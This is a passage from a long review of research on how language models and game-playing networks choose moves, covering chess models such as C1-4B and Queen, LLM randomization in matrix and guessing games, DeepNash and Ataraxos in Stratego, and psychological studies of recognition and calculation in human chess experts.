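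Tang and colleagues therefore first trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 39,000 example explanations. For each puzzle, Stockfish supplied the best line of play, and Gemini 3 Flash explained it as if working out the solution itself. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from nearly zero to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.1%. The finished model, C1-4B, outperformed Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% of the puzzles on its own. C1-4B wrote an average of 178 tokens per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote more than 6,000.

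Ethan Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) questions whether such scores show any understanding of chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, on about 13 million puzzle positions paired with the best move. It can only choose moves, and it answers immediately. On 20 types of puzzle, it found the right first move 70.3% of the time, compared with a published figure of 53.6% for C1-4B. It solved 74.5% of puzzles with mate in one to three moves, compared with 16.1% for ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on chess games and writing about chess.

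The comparison with C1-4B is imperfect because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles, and KinGPT had trained on more than 100 times as many puzzles. But the result shows that a model can do well on these puzzles without writing any analysis, so a high score can't prove that a model reasons about the position. The result also doesn't prove that the larger models rely on pattern matching, since two models can reach similar scores by different methods.

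Whole games provide stronger evidence that C1-4B, which had learned only from puzzles, has a narrow skill. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it in 32 games, and it lost them all. They also measured how often its first move avoided a mistake, meaning a loss of at least 10 percentage points in winning chances. It succeeded in 43.2% of puzzles but only 38.8% of ordinary positions. The other models they tested all did better in ordinary positions than in puzzles, presumably because ordinary positions usually have more than one acceptable move.

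A KinGPT variant trained only on games between versions of Stockfish had the opposite problem. It found the best move in 2.2% of the mate positions and made a legal move in 28.3%. Ethan Tang suggests from this that learning from games may not easily produce skill at puzzles. A simpler explanation is that this variant had only about 55,000 training positions, too few even to learn the rules. DeepMind's network learned from far more game positions and became good at puzzles.

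His tests also show that small changes in the prompt can have large effects. He tested two base models without fine-tuning, both with 3 billion parameters and pretrained on the same collection of text. When he told them that the position contained a forced mate, the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama.

In another experiment, Stockfish checked RedPajama's moves. The model had up to ten tries at each position, and after a bad or illegal move, the program described the error and listed legal alternatives. The model found the best move in 21.2% of positions, up from 1.2%. This result belongs with those that use tools, and it is weak evidence of the model's own skill, because ten random guesses in a position with 30 legal moves would include the best move about 29% of the time.

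Training on whole games has produced better players, though the published ratings should be read with caution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM to give the best move in a position and reported a rating of 1788 from matches against Stockfish. Ethan Tang calculated a rating of 1530 from the same kind of match results, and he notes that the model had up to ten tries at each move.

In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and examples from games. This raised its rating from 1335 to 1776, above every other non-reasoning model. In the fixed positions, the trained model chose a top-three move 40.2% of the time with a list of legal moves and 20.2% without one. They acknowledge that the model may still depend on memorization.

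### A language model with a chess network inside

Queen, the strongest player of this kind, gets much of its chess knowledge from a Leela network that already plays well without search. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University built Queen by combining this network, which has 240 million parameters, with SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion. They left the Leela network unchanged and added connections that let the language model read the Leela network's activations. As SmolLM3 generates text, it receives information about all 64 squares from successive Leela layers.

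In the first of three training stages, the language model learned to answer factual questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square or which moves would be legal after a given sequence of up to eight moves. Only the new connections and some special tokens for pieces and squares changed during this stage. In the second stage, the model trained on about 8,600 explanations of positions written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

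The last stage was a training loop like AlphaZero's, but with text in place of visit counts. For each position, the model proposed three moves and explained the position after each. Another language model combined the three explanations into one. The program kept the combined explanation only if Stockfish judged its main line better than the original, and it trained the next version of the model on the explanations it kept. Each version therefore learned to produce in one text what the previous version had needed several texts to work out. Stockfish also chose the positions and supplied a good move when all three proposals were mistakes, so the improvement did not come only from the model's own analysis.

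Over seven rounds, Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697; the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating is 2730. With only 32 games per version, a rating could easily be off by 100 points, and one version was rated 105 points below the one before it. But Queen's 496-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be chance. Queen writes an explanation along with its move, so this result applies to a chess network combined with short written text, not to choosing a move in one shot.

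To find out how much the Leela network contributes, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version that received a written list of the pieces instead. They trained it only through the first two stages, so the fair comparison is with the early Queen rated 1782.

| Version after the second stage | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the Leela network | 514 | 9.7% |
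| With the Leela network, but without the factual questions | 514 | 1.3% |

C1-4B, which lost every game, also received 514, so that figure is probably the bottom of the scale rather than a measured strength. The language model clearly needed Leela's knowledge, but it had to learn to interpret that knowledge before it could use it.

Queen still plays worse than its Leela network does alone. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words. They also checked whether Queen just copies Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen picked a different move 53.8% of the time, so it does not copy Leela exactly. However, the choice matters little in such positions, and the test does not show whether Queen departs from Leela when only one move is good.

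Queen's advantage over general models is mainly in choosing the first move. On 1,000 puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Bhaskar and colleagues checked the whole line that each model predicted, 68.8% of Queen's lines and 66.9% of Gemini's were free of mistakes. So when the first move was sound, Queen completed the line without a mistake in about 75% of cases and Gemini in about 81%. The comparison is rough, because Queen's additional sound first moves may have come on harder puzzles. It still suggests that Queen's better first moves come from the chess network, and that a general model with long reasoning is at least as good at working out the moves that follow.

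## One-shot choices in matrix, guessing and hidden-information games

In chess, a move that forces a win does so against any opponent, so a network can learn the best move from the position alone. But when two players choose at the same moment, or each has information the other lacks, the best choice depends on what the other player will do, and the other player faces the same problem. Sometimes the only safe strategy is to choose at random with the right probabilities.

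### Dominance, equilibrium and mixed strategies

A matrix game is a table of what each player earns for every combination of choices. Some matrix games are easy because one choice dominates another, meaning that it sometimes does better and never does worse, whatever the other player chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting dominates cooperating because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cares only about this one game therefore doesn't need to predict the other's choice.

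In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. Some other games have no equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice, so players need a mixed strategy, which gives each choice a probability.

Suppose you and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The opponent pays you 3 if you both choose heads, 1 if you both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. The game is zero-sum, because whatever you win the opponent loses. If you always play heads to get the larger prize, the opponent will always play tails and you win nothing. If you play heads with probability p, you win 3p on average when the opponent plays heads and 1 - p when the opponent plays tails. An opponent who knows p will choose whichever is smaller, so you do best by making them equal:

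3p = 1 - p, so p = 1/4.

You then win 0.75 per game on average, whatever the opponent does. By the same calculation, the opponent should also play heads one time in four.

Chess programs that use a policy network usually play its most probable move. Under that rule, a network that had learned the correct probabilities for this game would always play tails, and an opponent who noticed would always play heads and pay nothing. To use a mixed strategy, the program has to pick its move at random according to the probabilities.

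### Language models asked to be unpredictable

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models in a game that the economists Goeree and Holt had used with people in 2001. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. In one version the prizes, with Row's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

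In equilibrium Row plays Top half the time, even though the $80 prize makes Top tempting. Row's probabilities have to make Left and Right equally good for Column, so they depend only on Column's prizes. The $80 prize affects Column's strategy instead, and Column should play Left one time in eight. In other versions Foster reduced the $80 to $40 or $20, which means Column should play Left a quarter or half of the time, while Row's strategy stays the same. He also multiplied all the prizes, which were hypothetical, by 10 or 100.

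Each decision was made in a new conversation, and the actions were given letters as neutral names. Three models with public weights either returned only a letter or reasoned in writing first. When they answered immediately, their choices depended heavily on how the prompt presented the actions. In one version with a middle-sized top prize, Google's Gemma 4, playing as Row, always chose the action listed first. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was named Z than when it was named W.

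Written reasoning made the models respond to the prizes, but in the wrong way. When the top prize was largest, all six models playing as Row chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, compared with 96% for humans. A Column player who expected this could always play Right, and Row would then earn about $10 per game instead of the equilibrium average of $18.75.

Foster read a random sample of the replies. All 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. One noted that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This is defensible in a game played once, because both actions have the same average payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But an opponent who can predict the argument can exploit the choice. Many people may use copies of the same model, so an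 opponent could learn its habits from one copy and use them against another.

To separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out, Foster also told the models which probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. A player that did this would always play tails when told to play heads one time in four. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but none of the three models with public weights matched the stated probabilities at any temperature.

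The models chose differently when they were shown their earlier choices. When the two probabilities were equal, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. They chose each letter about equally often, but an opponent could predict the next choice from the last one.

A tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 did help. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the correct probabilities and the actual choices of models that reasoned in writing.

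| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Row and Column game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

With the tool, every model followed stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows. In the game, using the tool was optional, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions with the two larger prizes. Foster estimated that, against four of the models, an opponent who had studied a sample of their choices could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

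An earlier experiment, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), also separated deciding to randomize from producing random choices. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt, while stronger ones randomized more when the prompt stated that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

Other games reward players for being predictable. In the battle of the sexes, two people prefer different outings, but each would rather go along with the other than go alone. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) found that language models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but poorly in this game. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma protects a player whatever the other does, but in the battle of the sexes a player must correctly predict the other's choice to choose well.

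### Guessing what others will guess

In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and no higher guess makes sense. If everyone realizes this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on toward 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, unless only whole numbers are allowed, in which case everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium.

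People seldom reason that far, and level-k theory models them as stopping after a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average pick is 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the best-known experiment in 1995, with groups of 15 to 18 undergraduates. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gives her first-round average as 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. With that average, the best guess is about 24, close to the level-2 guess, so a perfectly logical player who chose 0 would have lost. In later rounds, after seeing the results, the students moved toward 0.

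With only two players, choosing 0 is a dominant strategy, because two thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower number. In a 2008 experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, however, only 10% of students and 37% of audience members at academic conferences on decision-making chose it.

The economists Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11-20 money request game to make levels of reasoning easier to see. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. With any fixed pair of requests, at least one player could gain by changing, so the equilibrium is mixed. In that equilibrium, every request in use earns 20 on average, the amount that asking for 20 guarantees. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus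 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

A single answer in this game doesn't determine a player's level. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) points out that level 9 asks for 11, level 10 goes back to 20, and level 11 asks for 19, the same as level 1. In practice people don't reason that far, and most of Arad and Rubinstein's participants fit level 2 or 3.

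### How language models guess

Early chat models showed no strategic depth in the guessing game. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in a three-player version.

Alekseenko and colleagues tested five newer models, each in place of one participant in earlier human experiments. The prompt described the other players and asked for an explanation followed by a number, so each guess came after short written reasoning. The table gives average guesses in groups of 18.

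| Player | Against Nagel's students | Same, with reworded prompt | Against economics students | Against a conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 36.7 | | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

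All five models guessed lower than Nagel's students. They also all guessed lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, so they took the description of their opponents into account. With the original prompt, the two GPT models came closest to the winning number of about 24, while Llama's guess of 2.8 was too low and would have suited much more sophisticated opponents. In the two-player game against economics students, none of the models reliably chose the dominant 0, and their averages ranged from 19 to 26.

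*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) compared three standard chat models with three reasoning models, collecting 100 answers from each. Kader and Lee estimated the average number of reasoning steps with a variant of level-k theory in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. They also varied the number of players and the fraction of the average that players had to aim for.

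| Player | 2/3 of average | 1/2 of average | 4/3 of average | 2/3, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| People | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

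Each reasoning model scored higher than the standard model from the same company in nearly every version. This is weaker evidence for the value of written reasoning than Foster's comparison, because the models also differ in training. The human estimates are also uncertain, since the 0 in the first column has a confidence interval that extends to 1.1, and Nagel's average of 36.7 is close to level 1.

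### Recall or reasoning

The guessing game is famous, so a model may have read the answer. Kader and Lee's version with 4/3 of the average is a good test of whether models can reason without relying on that answer. Starting from 50, the guesses rise to 67, 89 and then the limit of 100, so the equilibrium takes fewer steps to find than in the usual game. Yet the three standard models showed no strategic reasoning, and the reasoning models showed far less than in the usual game. Two of the reasoning models also have a 0 in the table, but Kader and Lee's other estimate, based on ordinary level-k theory, indicates that some of their answers were not random. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. When the models played ten rounds and saw the results of each, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the equilibrium, so they could learn the new direction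 from feedback.

The 11-20 game is less famous, and *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) uses it partly because models are less likely to have memorized it. In Kader and Lee's tests, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned as deeply as people in this game. The other models rarely got past level 1, including o1-preview, which had done best in the guessing game. But people also change their answers when the game changes. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a variant with the same equilibrium in which human requests shifted noticeably toward 18 to 20. A change in a model's answers is therefore suspicious mainly when the new game is no harder, as with 4/3.

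The wording of the prompt also affects play. Alekseenko and colleagues found that the overall pattern held when they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, but GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students rose from 22 to 34, which moved it from level 2 to level 1. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports a larger effect in a game much like Foster's. When the researchers presented nearly the same game in a different setting, the models were much less likely to look for the game-theoretic solution. Instead, they tried to guess what the other player was thinking, and their choices became erratic.

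Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models retrieve a level of reasoning they associate with a type of game. He tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. This is exactly 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after two steps of elimination. It is a poor guess against people. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 44.5 with its weights stored at eight bits each and 0.9 at four bits. Rounding the weights more coarsely therefore produced a guess that could be mistaken for deep reasoning.

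Teo's other evidence comes from a ten-round game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4, so the group gains from contributions but each individual earns more by keeping everything. People's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. The largest model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it usually kept contributing in a round that the prompt identified as the last. These results fit retrieval better than calculation, at least for these fairly old and small models.

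### A network that learned to bluff

A language model's forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token, so its design allows it to play a mixed strategy in one pass. The difficulty is getting the right probabilities. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network could learn them for a much larger game. DeepMind trained the network, DeepNash, to play Stratego by self-play, without human games or search.

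In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on one side of the board and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker piece is removed. Search is difficult partly because the opponent's pieces could be in any of more than 10^33 arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for an opponent in Texas hold'em. The value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. For example, advancing a weak piece boldly works as a bluff only if the player sometimes advances strong pieces the same way.

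Ordinary self-play tends to go in circles in these games. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other doesn't, a player who favors heads teaches the opponent to play tails. The first player then learns to play tails, and the chase continues. DeepNash's training method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, slows the chase in three steps:

1. It changes the rewards using a reference policy. A player loses a little for choosing an action more often than the reference policy would, and gains a little when the opponent does so.
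2. Both players learn under these rewards. Actions that earn more than average become more probable, and the penalties make the probabilities settle instead of circling.
3. The settled policy becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

In a demonstration on matching pennies, both players' reference policies started at 99.9% heads. After the first cycle, one player chose heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the steps provably leads to a Nash equilibrium in simple games like this one. In Stratego, a neural network approximates the steps.

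DeepNash's network gives a probability to each move, and the program uses these probabilities to pick one at random after removing very unlikely moves and some obvious mistakes. It also varies its starting arrangement of pieces, because a predictable setup would reveal where the flag is. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. On the Gravon website, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and placed third.

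Perolat and colleagues give several examples of play that looks like bluffing. In one, DeepNash chased an enemy 8 with an unidentified Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if it were the 10. The opponent tried to trap the supposed 10 with a Spy, the only piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability, presumably because the capture would have revealed the 9. DeepNash learned these tactics, rather than being programmed with them, as part of a strategy that works well on average against opponents who are also learning.

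DeepNash's results against humans were less impressive than they first appeared. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

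### What search added in Stratego

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which adds search to a self-play network. They trained it on 163 million games for less than $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash's training took 5.5 billion games and would cost at least $3 million.

Before each move, a second network guesses possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, based on the game so far. For each guess, the program tries candidate moves and has the main network play both sides for up to 40 turns. It averages the network's evaluations of the resulting positions and uses the average to adjust the move probabilities, with penalties that keep the adjustment small. The program then picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities, so the improved strategy is still mixed.

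Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

Without search, the network had an Elo rating of 2095 in tests against other versions of the program. Search raised this to 2218, for an expected score of 67% against the network alone, but used about 300 times as much computing time per move. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo fits Stratego poorly because random play narrows the margins between players. Even so, the 123-point gain is far smaller than the 440 points that 400 simulations added to Leela's value player in chess. Their search only imitates one further step of training, so a more powerful method might add more.

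The program's rating fell to 2148 when it guessed hidden pieces without using the evidence from the game. In a separate variation, the researchers removed the penalty that kept the search close to the network's own policy, and the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The search assumes that both sides will continue to play like the network, so without the penalty it exploited quirks in the network's play that real opponents don't share.

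The clearest test of the network without search came in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per side. Sokota and colleagues had not finished training the network that guesses hidden pieces, so they first tested the main network alone. It played 50 games against each of three two-time world champions.

| Opponent's world rank | Search | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
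| 4 | No | 29 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 (Niemeijer) | No | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 (Niemeijer) | Yes | 31 | 5 | 14 |

The network won all three matches without search, though the 26-21 result could easily be luck. With search, its score against Niemeijer rose from 55% to 67%, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar strategy. In the card game *dou dizhu*, the network alone beat the best earlier program, and search again increased its lead.

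Self-play has produced similar results in Generals.io, a real-time war game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer policy for seven days on four graphics cards. The policy beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

The human opponents had at most 100 games against the Barrage program to find a weakness. The attackers that exposed flaws in Go programs trained for far longer against a frozen copy of their target, which is a much harder test of whether a strategy is close to equilibrium.

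## Recognition and calculation in human experts

Psychologists studied the balance between recognition and calculation in human players long before neural networks could play chess well. Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move, as he describes in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978). He found no large difference between stronger and weaker players in how many positions they examined or how far ahead they looked, which suggests that skill does not come mainly from calculation. Even grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations. But they soon found good moves to analyze, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

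The psychologist Dennis Holding later objected that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a difference in depth. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) compared 48 Swiss players, who each had up to 30 minutes to think about one of de Groot's positions. The table gives averages for groups of 12 and counts each player's turn as one move.

| Level | Rating | Positions mentioned | Average depth in moves | First moves considered |
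|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Masters looked about two moves further ahead than the weakest group, so Holding was partly right. The differences between groups in the number of positions examined could easily be due to chance. Masters also considered half as many first moves as Class A players, which fits de Groot's view that masters recognize the promising ones. Average search depth explained about 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves.

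The balance also depends on the position. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) repeated the experiment with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. *Adaptive expert decision making* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2004) used complex positions instead, and stronger players searched much more and much deeper than weaker ones. Some of the search figures for strong masters were ten times as high as in earlier studies. The paper concluded that experts switch between recognition and search as the task demands, and that earlier researchers had greatly underestimated how much experts can search.

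### Chunks

De Groot found a clearer difference in memory. He showed players a position for a few seconds and then had them rebuild it from memory. According to ChessBase, grandmasters and masters placed 93% of the pieces correctly, experts 72% and weaker club players 51%. In an example from *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), the former world champion Max Euwe remembered all 22 pieces in a position, and an average player remembered nine.

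Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether masters simply have better memories by showing positions to a master, a Class A player and a beginner for five seconds each. Some positions came from games between strong players, and others had randomly scattered pieces. In real middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly from memory, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. On the scrambled boards the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. With only one player at each level and two scrambled middle-game boards per player, the study could have missed a small advantage, but it rules out a generally superior memory as the main explanation for the master's better recall of real positions.

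Chase and Simon proposed that players remember chunks, which are arrangements of pieces they have learned to see as one unit, such as a castled king with its rook and the pawns in front of it. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be storing four or five pieces in each item. Each item is a label that gives the player access to the full arrangement in long-term memory. To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon timed players as they put pieces on the board and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk.

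Remembering whole games seems to contribute little to the master's recall. In a further test with nine positions, the master recognized four and recalled 83% of the pieces in those, compared with 79% in the other five. The master was therefore using patterns that recur in many games. The chess networks have a similar ability, since they play well in positions that did not occur in their training data.

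According to the theory, each familiar pattern also brings to mind a move that often works there, and the player then considers it. The memory experiments don't test this step, because players could become good at remembering positions as a side effect of years spent calculating. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst also objected that chunks of a few pieces are too small to suggest a specific move.

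### Taking away the time to calculate

A more direct test is to limit the time for calculation and measure how much strength a player loses. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used results from simultaneous exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. If each opponent averages three minutes per move, a player with six boards has about 30 seconds per move. They found that Kasparov was only slightly weaker than in tournaments. After they added four more matches, his median result corresponded to a rating of 2682. His tournament rating in those years ranged from about 2700 to over 2800, so the loss was probably around 100 points. The estimate is rough because the middle half of the results spread over 200 points and all the results came from one exceptional player.

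Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied many more players, using three samples of blitz tournaments. Each player had five minutes for the whole game, an average of 7.5 seconds per move according to innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*. This is less than 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' normal ratings (a correlation of 0.9), much more than would be expected if skill depended mainly on slow calculation. The relationship was weaker among lower-ranked players.

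This correlation shows that blitz ranks players in nearly the same order as slow chess, but not that they play nearly as well in blitz. If every player lost exactly 300 points of strength without calculation, the correlation would still be perfect. The AlphaZero and Leela networks show a similar pattern. Leela's network is stronger both with and without search, although search adds more than 400 points to each.

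Burns also expected that limiting search would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, and his data confirmed it. The effect was smaller among stronger players, which suggests they rely more on fast recognition. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, reached a different conclusion after finding that rating differences predict game results less well as the time limit gets shorter. If the better player's advantage came almost entirely from recognition, less time should not reduce it.

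The strongest objection to both the Kasparov and the blitz evidence is that fast play still leaves time to calculate. Chang and Lane found in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) that blitz players make most moves very quickly and save considerable time for the key ones. Stronger players also calculated more, and more accurately, than weaker ones. In a five-minute game, a player who spends two seconds on each of 30 routine moves has four minutes left for the other ten, or 24 seconds each.

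Nobody knows how many positions a player can examine in 24 seconds. Gobet's masters mentioned about five positions a minute, or about two in 24 seconds, but people presumably think faster than they talk. If experts can search ten times as fast, as some of the figures from Campitelli and Gobet might suggest, they could examine about 20. That is enough to check a short forced line, and a player who has found a good candidate move may not need to check more. Kasparov had 30 seconds per move, so he had at least as much opportunity to calculate. These studies therefore show that experts can play well with little calculation, but don't establish whether they can play well without any.

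### What deliberation adds

Experts play better when they have longer to think. Moxley and colleagues tested this in 2012 with tactical problems that had a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the move each player preferred at first with the one the player finally chose. Both experts and weaker players improved with deliberation, on easy and hard problems alike. Chabris and Hearst found a similar benefit in real games, where grandmasters made more serious errors in rapid games than in slow ones. Chabris and Hearst defined a serious error as a move that worsened the player's position by at least 1.5 pawns, and they found the same pattern with stricter definitions.

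In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players chose a move quickly and could then reconsider it. Less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions than with strategic ones, especially under time pressure. Searchless networks also tend to lose through tactical mistakes.

Move times in ordinary games can make longer thought look harmful. Silicon Canals describes research in which players with more total time made better moves, but the moves they spent longest on within a game tended to be worse. This is probably because people think longest in difficult positions, where they would have made even worse moves without the extra thought.

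Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested how well people choose when to think. They had Stockfish analyze each position from about 12.5 million Lichess games twice, once looking one move ahead and once looking 15. They defined the benefit of computation as the difference in winning chances between the two recommended moves. In one example, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with Black's queen. The deeper search finds that this exposes Black's king to a rook sacrifice and a forced mate, and recommends offering a queen trade instead.

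Players thought longer in positions where deeper search was more valuable, at all 11 time limits in the study. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit of deeper search was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, though the correlation within a game was only about 0.1 to 0.2. Part of chess skill thus seems to be recognizing which positions need calculation.

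### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is too complicated for researchers to infer from a player's moves exactly how far ahead the player looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The researchers built a model that plays like a person. It scores positions by counting patterns such as three in a row, then extends the most promising lines of play in a search tree. It also adds random errors and sometimes overlooks a pattern.

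After being fitted to each person's play, the model predicted 40.8% of that person's moves in games not used for fitting. The squares it searched also resembled the squares people looked at. These results are good evidence that people use some form of tree search, though other models might also fit.

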